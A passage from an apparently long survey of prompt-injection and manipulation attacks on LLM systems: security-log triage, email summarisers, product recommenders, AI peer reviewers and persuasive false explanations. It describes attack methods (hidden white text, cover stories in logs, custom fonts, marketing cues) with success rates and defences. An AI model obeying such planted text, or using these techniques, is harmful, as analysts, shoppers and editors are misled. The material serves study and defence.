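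A summary also gives planted text more ways to influence the result than a label does, because the model has to choose which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt. A label is a single word, and a benign label is plainly wrong if the entry shows an attack. None of the summaries distorted by imitated structure under the plain prompt contained an explicit benign label, so a monitoring tool that searched for false benign labels would have missed them all. The summaries instead left out the attack, softened its description or concluded that nobody needed to act.

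An analyst can check a false statement against the log entry it describes, but to find an omission they would have to read the source material, which the summary was meant to spare them. Provenance doesn't reveal omissions either, because it covers only what the summary contains. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite specific fields for any benign judgement, but a summary that never mentions the attack may contain no such judgement. Software could check that every high-severity alert appears somewhere in the summary, though a softened description would still pass.

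Models also leave out a lot when nobody is attacking them, so a gap in a summary isn't a sign of tampering. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests AI agents that investigate intrusions and must cite log records in their reports. Across eleven models, the agents retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attack actions they could have found, but the citations a reader would check were enough to establish only 25.0%.

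### Other models and larger batches of logs

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the text across several entries, which defeats filters that examine one entry at a time, still worked 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

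The 83.4% is much higher than Pandey and Bhujang's average of 26.6%, but the two figures measure different things. Karanjai and colleagues counted four attacker goals, including false alarms and information theft as well as concealment. A model that can be made to print an attacker's text won't necessarily overlook an intrusion.

Models also differ widely when they read the same text. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents, which read cloud logs and run commands to fix faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the commands planted in the logs verbatim, whereas Llama 3.3 70B did so 86.2% of the time. An instruction not to carry out fixes reduced the rate to zero for most models, but only to 30.0% for Llama. These agents could cause damage without deceiving an operator, so the rates don't apply to triage. However, the differences between models show that one model's results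 may be a poor guide to another's.

The number of entries matters too, because planted text has no effect on an assistant that uses retrieval unless the search selects it. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a self-published study, measured the search and the model's response separately in 2,250 runs with five small open models. The planted text was meant to make the summary direct the analyst to a contact address the attacker controlled. It succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall, but in 60.4% when the system held only ten log entries, one of them poisoned.

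With 100 entries and one poisoned, the search never selected the planted text, so the zero success rate doesn't show whether the models would have resisted it. With 50 entries, the search selected it every time and the attack still failed. Large batches may therefore dilute planted text, but analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious events, which recreates the small batches that favour the attacker. Repeating the text in several of the ten entries didn't help the attacker. The success rate was only 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the repetition as noise.

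The security company LevelBlue demonstrated an attack through Windows event logs that a Microsoft system summarised. Microsoft decided the problem did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which crafted requests left misleading records that led AI agents to compromise the computer clusters they managed. A filter designed around the structure of those records blocked the attacks without harming normal performance.

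### Cover stories and repeated attempts

Pandey and Bhujang's attacker used fixed text, but a real attacker could rewrite any text that failed. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this kind of adaptive attack on two newer Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4. The models triaged alerts from a simulated 200-person company, closing those they classified as harmless and leaving the rest for an analyst.

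Fixed commands caused Flash-Lite to close only one case and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then had another model write text for the fields that an intruder controls. That model saw only whether the alert was closed, and could revise the text and try again. The text that succeeded gave an innocent explanation for the activity, such as a false claim that someone had authorised it, and contained no commands.

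Developers often tell a model to treat everything in a log as data and never as an instruction. This defence is much less useful against a cover story, which is false data rather than an instruction, so a model can follow the rule perfectly and still be misled. Human analysts can be misled in the same way, but they can phone the person who supposedly gave permission.

Flash-Lite wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any planted text. The attacker got it to close 22% of the remaining 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without planted text. The attacker got it to close 17% of the rest, or about four cases, on the first attempt, and three more attempts added none. About half of Gemini 4's wrong closures therefore happened without planted text. A few of the others may be due to chance, because Gemini 4 doesn't always give the same verdict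 on the same alert.

The figure for eight attempts assumes that the attacker learns each verdict. Most outsiders can't see whether a SOC has closed an alert, so the first-attempt figures are probably more realistic for them. But an attacker who can buy the same product could test attacks on their own copy until one works.

Canale also tested limits on what the model could decide. In the full system, alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, as did certain rare and severe signals. The model could close other alerts only if it reported high confidence. As a result, 102 of the 127 attacks the system detected reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's output. The model hid none of the other 25, but it hid four attacks in three new simulated datasets.

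The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks in this system and failed each time. It got an alert closed twice, but each time another alert about the same attack stayed open. Seven attempts is a small sample, since an attacker who succeeds 35% of the time would still fail seven times in a row about 5% of the time. The simulation also had unusually complete logs, which made it easier to connect several alerts to one attack.

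### Errors without manipulation

Even with no planted text, triage models miss many attacks. In Canale's main triage test, 39 attacks produced alerts. Flash-Lite closed every alert for 17 of them and Gemini 4 for 12, so an analyst would never have seen those attacks. The models also removed about 90% of false alarms, so a SOC might still want them. With tools for further investigation, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 9 attacks instead of 12, but false alarms rose from 3.3 to 9.3 a day.

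*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a benchmark from October 2026. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave 1,247 alerts to agents built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. An attack had caused 225 of the alerts. The agents could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating an alert, and nobody had planted text to mislead them. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and the agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on the design. The simplest design, which answered after at most three searches, missed the fewest.

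The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that they looked in the wrong place. One design, which chose each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30.3% when at least one search found something. The two designs that asked agents to review their own decisions made more errors as a result, correcting 41 mistakes between them but introducing 211.

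These figures are counts of missed alerts, not missed attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of scanning in one campaign, so an analyst who received a few of them might have discovered the rest. Canale's count of hidden attacks is closer to what a SOC needs to know, though it comes from a simulation.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, barely more than the 18.0% that were real attacks.

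AIDA looks much better than the other designs, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test it against planted text, and they acknowledge that evidence influenced by an attacker could mislead it. Its rule for closing alerts requires positive evidence, so an empty search is not enough, but a planted cover story supplies that evidence. The three agents also share retrieved records, so a false explanation in those records could mislead all of them.

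Training can also make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale trained a small open model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and 0 for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earns 0.5p, leaving aside small rewards for citing evidence. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4, but few SOCs would want to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

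Before this training, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it hadn't seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% across six runs. Canale thinks the reward may explain the change but could not test this directly. A heavier penalty for closing attack alerts gave mixed results.

### Hidden text in email summaries

Outsiders can reach a model just as directly through email, where attackers usually want to add something to the summary. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems. The sender hid instructions in an email, for example as white text on a white background. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini for a summary, the summary included a false security warning that appeared to come from Google.

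TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) reports a demonstration in which Gemini's summary of an email claimed that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a support number to call. Google replied that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack. The email needed no link or attachment, so a recipient who had learned to look for those would have found neither. They could have noticed that the warning wasn't in the visible email, but a security notice from Gemini wouldn't necessarily come from the email.

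The problem also affected Microsoft Copilot. Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, reports that the security company Permiso used text in emails to insert similar warnings into Copilot's summaries. According to Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026), Permiso tested Copilot in two places in Outlook and one in Teams, and found the Teams version most susceptible. Copilot sometimes ignored the planted text or refused to follow it.

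A test from August 2026 shows that hidden text can also replace facts. Forcepoint's *HTML payload hijacks email summarizer* describes ten summaries of a clean email and ten of a version with hidden text. The summaries of the clean email all gave the correct contact and deadline. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the attacker's sum of money and date, and none named the real contact or deadline. Forcepoint's researchers decided what would count as success before they ran the test, which makes the result more convincing. But they tested only one email, so the result shows that this attack was reliable but not that most such emails would work.

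This substitution combines a false statement with an omission, and may be harder to notice than an added warning because readers expect an invoice summary to contain an amount and a date. They would have to compare the summary with the email to see that these details were wrong.

Removing invisible text before the model reads an email would block many of these attacks, but not all. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports a version that uses an invented email conversation and no hidden text, so a hidden-text filter wouldn't stop it. Similarly, a rule against obeying instructions doesn't stop a cover story in a log.

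Criminals have started to use hidden text against software that reads email. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails padded with text too small for people to see, including an entire romance novel, apparently so that an AI filter would judge them harmless. The security company Sublime Security found dozens of examples but did not see the tactic succeed. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported that the security company Barracuda had found a campaign in which attackers used the visible email to try to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment, and hidden instructions to try to make an AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

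## Tests on AI systems: rankings, recommendations and scores

While an intruder wants a SOC assistant to overlook something, sellers, job applicants and authors usually want to be noticed, so they try to move up a list or earn a higher score. An item that moves into the top places on a list pushes another one down, and the operator may never find out which.

### How a language model ranks things

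When a shopper asks an AI assistant to suggest a coffee machine, the system first retrieves candidates from a shop's catalogue or the web. It adds their text to the model's input, and the model compares them. Developers can have the model rank the whole list, repeatedly choose the better of two items, or score each item separately so that ordinary software can sort the scores. The model then writes an answer, which normally names a few items and gives reasons for choosing them. Tools that rank CVs or score research papers work similarly, except that the organisation already has the CVs or papers.

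Older ranking systems relied on matching words or on learned numerical signals. A language model takes in each candidate's full text, so, as *SCI-Defense* (2026) points out, the rhetoric of that text can sway the decision. People outside the organisation can act at every step:

| Step | What a seller, applicant or author can do |
|---|---|
| Retrieve candidates | Use the words that a search is likely to look for |
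| Read their text | Add text that software extracts but people don't see |
| Compare or score | Make claims that appeal to the model, or plant an instruction to prefer one item or reject a rival |
| Write the answer | Supply statistics and quotations that the model may repeat as reasons |

Most tests start at the second step, because the researchers give the model a fixed set of items. These tests don't measure how hard it is to get an item retrieved. In some of the Emerging Evaluations Project's log tests, planted text failed because it wasn't retrieved.

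### From hidden keywords to generative engine optimisation

Website owners have long practised search engine optimisation, which means adjusting a page so that search engines rank it higher. According to *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026), white text on a white background was already a known trick 25 years ago.

In 2024, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimisation, the equivalent of search engine optimisation for search tools that write an answer. *SCI-Defense* reports their finding that adding citations, quotations or statistics to a source could raise its visibility in the answers by up to about 40%. Those additions might also make a page more useful, if the statistics are true.

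Kumar and Lakkaraju went further the same year, using automated optimisation to find text that made a model recommend a product more often. Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, object that this method produces unnatural strings, which a shop could easily detect. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr attacked live AI search products, in some cases with planted text that suppressed competitors. Their method resembled prompt injection combined with persuasion, and they acknowledged that it was also easy to detect. Pfrommer and colleagues used injected content to manipulate conversational search engines, which reply in prose rather than with a list of links.

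*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) says these attackers face a trade-off between effect and stealth. It proposes a method that builds the added text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, weighing how much each choice raises the item's rank against how naturally it reads. The method uses a model's internal calculations, which outsiders can't normally see, so a seller would have to develop the text on an openly available model and hope it also worked on the shop's.

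### Product descriptions that appeal to a model

Ordinary marketing language may avoid the trade-off. Filandrianos and colleagues tested this with six models from Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, all released in 2024 or early 2025. They gave each model a general request for suggestions and a list of ten invented coffee machines, cameras or books, with prices, ratings and features. They changed one product's description at a time, shuffled the list to cancel out position bias, and repeated each test 100 times.

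In one version, another model rewrote the description around a device that marketers use on human buyers. It also paraphrased the other nine descriptions so that the target wouldn't stand out. The results for coffee machines varied a good deal by device:

| Device | Average change in how often a model recommended the product | Products affected, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of a discount | Up 10 to 37 percentage points | 2 to 9 |
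| Claim that many people buy it (social proof) | Up 10 to 20 points in five models, no clear change in one | 0 to 8 |
| Appeal to authority | Between 20 points down and 15 points up | 0 to 3 |
| Claim that few are left (scarcity) | Down 14 to 22 points in five models, no clear change in one | 0 to 6 |
| Claim that it is for select customers (exclusivity) | Down 24 to 30 points | 6 to 10 |

These averages cover only products whose recommendation rate changed by a statistically significant amount, so they overstate the effect a typical seller could expect. For example, social proof raised the rate by an average of 20 points in Meta's largest model, but that average covers only three of the ten products. If the rates for the other seven didn't change, the average over all ten was about 6 points.

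A single sentence written by a marketing expert worked better than the rewritten descriptions. Adding a claim of popularity to the end of coffee machines' descriptions raised recommendation rates by 22 to 42 points, depending on the AI model, and affected between six and ten products. Those products also moved up one or two places in the model's list. Popularity claims helped products that started low on the list most, while scarcity claims did the most harm to those near the top.

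The effect of scarcity and exclusivity claims on the models is surprising, because marketers use these claims successfully on people. Copy that persuades shoppers may not persuade the assistant advising them, and an honest seller who mentions that stock is running out may lose recommendations.

The discount results are the most worrying for shoppers. Filandrianos and colleagues compared halving a product's price with keeping the full price and adding a discount claim to its description. Among coffee machines whose recommendation rate changed significantly, the claim raised the average rate at least as much as the real price cut did in every model. With Claude 3.7, the average gains were 37 points for the claim and 1 point for the cut. Since each of these changes was statistically significant, the 1-point average almost certainly means that halving the price helped some products and hurt others.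 The claim and the cut also affected different numbers of products, so the comparison is rough.

### Why a shop can't simply filter such text

A shop can delete hidden instructions from product descriptions because they don't belong there. But claims that a product is discounted or popular may be true, and shoppers would want to know, so removing them all would make the descriptions less informative.

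Filandrianos and colleagues instead told the models to act as unbiased recommenders and concentrate on product features. Social proof still raised recommendation rates by 13 to 38 points among the affected coffee machines. Letting Claude 3.7 reason before it answered didn't remove the effect, and Meta's larger models were no more resistant than its small ones. A shop could check claims of popularity and discounts against its own sales records, which the researchers didn't test, but an independent search engine has no such records.

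The effects were weaker for real products. In a test with descriptions of ten laptops from Amazon, social proof raised the rates at which Claude 3.5 recommended three of them from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13%, and from 12% to 32%. The average gain was about 16 percentage points. The paper reports an average relative increase of 289%, but the laptop that started at 2% accounts for most of that figure. Real descriptions are longer and already contain sales talk, so one more claim probably has less effect.

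The wording of a product description has more influence when the shopper's request is vague. In preliminary tests, when the request included a condition such as a maximum price, the models tended to sort by that condition and ignore the rest. All of these tests had only ten products and one seller using the technique at a time.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Academic peer review has become a common test case for attacks on scores, since authors write the document being scored and benefit from a good review. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues hid instructions in 100 computer science papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading AI conferences, for *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (2026). They uploaded the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini through the normal web pages, as a reviewer might, and ran 5,600 trials. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini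 in 86%.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) breaks the results down by instruction. The first two instructions in the table would help an attacker. Conference organisers could use the others to catch reviewers who have a chatbot do their reviews.

| Hidden instruction | ChatGPT complied | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|
| Praise the paper | 93% | 86% |
| Criticise the paper | 53% | 79% |
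| Refuse to write a review | 80% | 90% |
| Insert a phrase that marks the review as AI-written | 90% | 89% |

A fifth kind told the assistant to send the user to a website, where organisers could log the visit. Instructions worked better at the beginning of a paper than at the end, by about 14 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini.

The 93% for praise is hard to interpret because chatbots often praise papers anyway. In a small check reported in *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o reviewed each of two ICLR-rejected papers five times, without any hidden text, and gave them positive reviews and very high ratings. Some of the 93% may therefore have been favourable even without hidden text. The other rows are more convincing, since an assistant would rarely refuse to write a review or insert a particular phrase by chance.

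Torrielli also compared the tone of the reviews with that of human reviews of the same papers, using software that scores text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). ChatGPT's reviews averaged 0.97 under an instruction to praise, while human reviews averaged 0.83 for accepted papers and 0.82 for rejected ones. Since the tone of human reviews hardly differed between accepted and rejected papers, a rise of 0.14 is weak evidence that a paper would be accepted. The instruction to criticise had a much clearer effect, lowering ChatGPT's average to 0.25 and Gemini's to about zero.

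### Do hidden instructions change the score?

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) measured scores directly in *This is an Excellent Paper* and reached a more reassuring result. In about 40,000 trials, models graded 72 student essays and 72 professional research papers out of 10, each with and without a hidden instruction to give full marks. The researchers varied the instruction's length and position.

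The instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark, across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Scores from Claude and GPT-5.2 barely changed, but Gemini 3 Pro scored the longer papers over 10 percentage points higher when a long instruction appeared at the beginning or in the middle. Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, or about two marks.

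Several differences between the studies could explain why this result seems to contradict the 78% and 86% from Torrielli and colleagues. The graders had to apply a rubric with five criteria, whereas the chatbots wrote free-form reviews. Wanjura and colleagues used simple instructions, while Torrielli designed his to blend into the document or resemble system directives. The models also differed. Without a test that changes one factor at a time, nobody can say which matters most. A conference that wants to use an AI reviewer would learn more from testing its own model and review form than from either average.

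Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 resisted the hidden text but reported it in only 1.4% of trials. An editor would get a fair score but no warning that the author had tried to cheat, so a conference needs a separate check. Searching for white text isn't enough, because *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) uses a custom font that shows people ordinary words while software extracts an instruction.

### Raising a score by rewording

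Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports attacks that rewrote only the abstract of a paper and left the science unchanged. The strongest attack succeeded about 38% of the time. It raised acceptance ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It worked without knowledge of the reviewing model. A rewrite took about five minutes and cost about $1.

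Ratings for soundness and significance rose too, although the research had not changed. When the original AI review recommended rejection, the success rate was over 50%. Part of that increase might be chance, since an unusually harsh review would tend to be followed by a milder one even with the same abstract.

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini are smaller than the models that resisted hidden instructions in the grading study, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a reworded abstract, like the cover stories in the log tests, contains no command for a model to ignore.

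In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers favour prestigious institutions and penalise cautious writing. Authors can't easily change institution, but they can delete caveats. If AI reviewers became common, authors would have a reason to remove the doubts that human readers most need to see.

### From a higher score to a decision

None of these experiments measured what people did with the changed output. Gal reasonably warns that inflated reviews "could" shift editors towards acceptance, but did not test whether they do.

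The size of the effect would depend on how people use the scores. Suppose an editor rejects every paper that an AI reviewer rates below 6. Rewording that adds 0.88 to a rating would lift papers rated between 5.12 and 6 over the threshold, but a paper rated 3 would still be rejected. An editor who reads every paper might not be influenced at all. If the number of places is fixed, each paper accepted because of rewording also displaces another, whose authors would have no reason to suspect it.

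If an assistant recommends a laptop in 30% of answers instead of 12%, the laptop appears in 18 more answers in every 100. If one shopper in ten buys the laptop after seeing it recommended, the seller gains about two sales. If shoppers treat the answer as a starting point and compare prices elsewhere, the gain could be close to zero.

### Where promotion becomes manipulation

People disagree about how much of this counts as an attack. One view is that sellers and authors have always chosen their words to persuade, and that writing for an AI reader is no different. *SCI-Defense* notes that text can change a ranking without containing any instruction, and that choosing the best item is "exactly what honest text is supposed to inform". A page with good sources may deserve to rank higher, and a clearer abstract also helps human readers. A ban on writing for AI would be hard to follow, because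 any seller whose customers use an assistant is already writing for one.

The opposing view is that moving an item up without improving it misleads shoppers and editors, who take a high position as a sign of quality. Under the criterion of Allahbakhsh and colleagues, a system meant to recommend the best value has failed if an invented discount changes its answer, whether or not the text contained a command. The technique also harms honest competitors, who either lose places or copy it. Once all ten sellers claim to have the most popular coffee machine, the claim no longer helps any of them, and the shopper learns nothing from it.

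Whether a tactic is manipulative seems to depend, in most cases, on whether the text is true and whether the decision-maker can see it. An invented discount is deceptive even when shoppers can see it, and a hidden instruction bypasses the person making the decision. A true statement about sales that shoppers can read is promotion, even if the seller included it because models respond to it. The reworded abstracts are harder to classify because they are visible and may be accurate. A rule against them would be almost impossible to enforce, since Gal found them hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. It makes more sense to expect whoever deploys an AI reviewer to check that rewording alone doesn't change its scores.

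The Decoder reports that after journalists found hidden instructions in preprints, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST called the practice unacceptable, but Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. On this account, the hidden text is a trap for reviewers who break the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects that defence and treats the practice as research misconduct. A trap has to leave a trace that someone can recognise later, such as an odd phrase in the review, but an instruction to praise the paper leaves no obvious trace and benefits the author.

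*Prompt Injection in Academic Papers* (Nair, 2026) quotes an ethics statement in which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) compares a hidden prompt to an attempted bribe. The comparison is a good answer to Waseda's argument, because offering a bribe is wrong even when the other person has no right to accept it.

ICML then used hidden instructions itself, adding text to submissions for its 2026 conference that told AI systems to include telltale phrases in their reviews. The conference required authors to review other submissions. The organisers caught about 2% of authors breaking the rules on AI use and rejected their papers, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. The true share was probably higher, since some AI systems would have ignored the text and some reviewers would have removed the phrases.

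Torrielli points out that organisers can rely on such traps only while models remain open to manipulation, because both uses exploit the same weakness. Traps can also harm innocent authors. NeurIPS set a similar one in 2026. According to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found the hidden text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed that the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper.

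## Experiments with people: summaries and explanations

A distorted summary only does harm if someone believes it. To test whether people do, researchers give some participants a misleading output and others an accurate one, then compare what the two groups trust, choose or remember. They usually produce the misleading version themselves instead of planting text that might cause a model to generate it. This lets them control what people read, but the results only show how readers respond to a misleading output, not how often an attacker could get one in front of them.

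### Explanations that hide a biased model

In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani studied misleading explanations of black boxes, models whose workings the user can't inspect. Explanation software approximates a black box with a few simple rules, and developers often judge the rules by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same answer. Lakkaraju and Bastani pointed out that rules with high fidelity can still hide a bias.

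Suppose a model advises judges on bail for 1,000 defendants, 200 of whom belong to an ethnic minority, and recommends refusing bail to exactly those 200. Of the 200, 190 live in one district, along with 20 of the other 800 defendants. The rule "refuse bail to people from that district" agrees with the model in 190 + 780 = 970 cases, a fidelity of 97%. A judge who checked the rule against the model's recommendations would find that they nearly always matched, but would not discover that the model was deciding by ethnicity.

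Lakkaraju and Bastani tested misleading explanations on people with relevant expertise and found that the explanations could lead them to trust an untrustworthy model. The attacker here is whoever supplies the model and its explanations. Expertise offers limited protection because the explanation omits the one fact an expert would object to.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Those explanations followed fixed templates, but a language model can write a new argument for any answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested what happens when a language model argues for a wrong answer. The same three researchers developed the model of reliance that predicted visible attacks would be self-limiting.

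In an adversarial explanation attack, the attacker changes only the explanation that the person reads, leaving the question and the AI system's wrong answer as they were. An attacker could do this by tampering with the instructions that set the style of explanations, or by rewriting the text on its way from the model to the screen. Both normally require the access of an insider or a software supplier, much more than the intruder in the SOC case had.

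The experiment had 205 participants, recruited from a US university and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each saw 40 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that developers use to test language models. The AI system gave the right answer with a valid explanation for 10 questions and a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation for the other 30. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations, each two to five sentences long, and the researchers discarded those that another model rated least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

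Fan and colleagues measure the attack by its trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a style of explanation s, the gap is

ΔT(q, s) = E_u[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E_u[T(u, q, e_B(q))].

T is the rating user u gives, e_A is the attacker's explanation, e_B is the valid one, and E_u is the average over users. A gap of +1 means people trusted the wrong answer one point more than the right one. A gap of zero is already bad for users, because their trust then doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. People who could tell right answers from wrong ones would produce a large negative gap.

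The gap varied widely between groups of trials:

| Trials | Wrong answer | Right answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's trust came from the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Participant's trust came from prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | about 4.5 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
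| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that people trusted wrong and right answers almost equally, and that there was a positive gap. The first conclusion is based on the top row of the table. Across all trials, people rated right answers 0.37 higher than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. By the paper's formula, the gap is slightly negative in the top row and more clearly negative overall. It is positive only for some subjects, for hard questions and for certain styles of explanation.

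### What the near-equal ratings show

The top row covers the trials, about 65% of the total, in which participants said that the explanation drove their trust. They gave this reason after seeing the answer. Someone who knew enough to spot a wrong answer would probably have cited their own knowledge instead, which removes that trial from the comparison. The remaining trials therefore contain a disproportionate number of people who could not check the answer. We would expect them to rate right and wrong answers similarly even if the explanations were only mildly persuasive.

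The prior-knowledge row is also hard to interpret. Participants could choose between the explanation, confidence in the answer, their attitude to AI and "other", and the paper treats confidence in the answer as prior knowledge. But a good explanation can also make people confident, which might be why wrong answers still averaged 4.47 in that row, above the midpoint of the scale.

Fan and colleagues support the claim of near-equality with a test that found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.253). This doesn't show that the ratings are equal, because a small or noisy study could miss a real difference. The range of plausible differences is more informative. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.04 in favour of wrong answers to 0.16 in favour of right ones. Even 0.16 is small on a seven-point scale, so "nearly equal" is a fair description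 of those trials. However, the calculation treats more than 5,000 ratings from only 205 people as independent, so the true uncertainty could be greater.

A more serious limitation is that the results are all ratings of trust, not measurements of reliance. An average of 4.53 is about half a point above neutral, and we don't know how many participants would have acted on an answer they rated 4 or 5. Fan and colleagues also report the share of trust that the attack preserved, which is about 99% here (4.53/4.59). An indifferent participant who rated every answer 4 would score 100% on this measure. The method from *Stuck on Suggestions* would have shown how often an explanation led someone to abandon a correct answer.

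The gap also mixes two effects, because the wrong and right answers differ in more than persuasiveness. Suppose people would have rated a wrong answer 4.50 with a plain, unpersuasive explanation. The attacker's explanation would then have added only 0.03, and most of the problem would be that people couldn't answer the question. Measuring the attack's own effect requires comparing persuasive and plain explanations of the same wrong answer.

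### Difficulty, evidence and tone

Question difficulty had one of the largest effects. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. This fits the earlier finding that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking is easy. An attacker would do best to target cases the operator can't easily verify, which are also the cases where operators most want help.

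The differences between subject areas may have the same cause. Fan and colleagues suggest that people accept authoritative claims more readily in factual fields such as medicine, while faulty reasoning is easier to notice in mathematics or law. But the medical questions may have been harder for these participants, and the published averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers varied the explanations' kind of reasoning, evidence, tone and visual presentation. Citations and statistics raised trust in almost every subject, and formulas did about as well in mathematics. A neutral tone, which was the baseline, worked better than flattery or sympathy in most subjects, so attempts to manipulate people through tone mostly failed. Readers may find it easier to resist a flattering explanation than a dull one that contains a false statistic.

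Some combinations of styles had a clearly positive gap, the highest being +0.91 and the tenth highest +0.49. These figures are probably too high. The researchers tested 126 combinations (7 kinds of reasoning, 3 of evidence, 3 tones and 2 formats), so if they spread the 6,150 wrong-answer trials evenly, each combination received about 49 ratings, on questions of varying subject and difficulty. With so few ratings per combination, some averages will be high by luck, and choosing the top ten favours those. A second experiment with only the leading combinations would show how much of their advantage remains in new data.

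### Who was taken in, and whether they learned

People without a degree rated wrong answers 0.19 lower than right ones, while those with a bachelor's degree rated them 0.56 lower and those with a master's 0.59 lower. The difference was 0.14 among people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 among those aged 65 and over, though few participants were that old.

Whether people who already had strong trust in AI count as especially vulnerable depends on the measure. Fan and colleagues count them among the most vulnerable because they rated wrong answers higher on average (4.61) than other groups did. But they rated right answers 5.78, so their gap was −1.17, one of the largest drops in the study. By that measure, which the paper itself proposes, they distinguished right from wrong unusually well. An organisation that wanted to know which staff were at risk would need to know how high a rating leads to action.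 If people act on anything rated above 4, this group's high ratings of wrong answers matter more than its large drop.

Trust fell slightly during the experiment, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The fitted decline was 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 over the session. Ratings barely depended on whether the previous answer had been right or wrong. When participants rated their general trust in AI before and after the experiment, 10.1% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", while 10.9% moved the other way.

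Participants got no feedback on which answers were wrong. Their weak learning therefore supports the suspicion that attacks don't become less effective over time when feedback is rare.

Fan and colleagues report that trust fell from 4.1 after one "detected" attack to about 2.0 after ten in a row. However, they counted any wrong answer rated 1 to 3 as detected, so a participant who distrusts everything would produce long runs of "detected" attacks followed by another low rating, without having learned anything. Showing that detection itself reduces trust would require tracking each participant's ratings over time.

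### Readers who don't notice the influence

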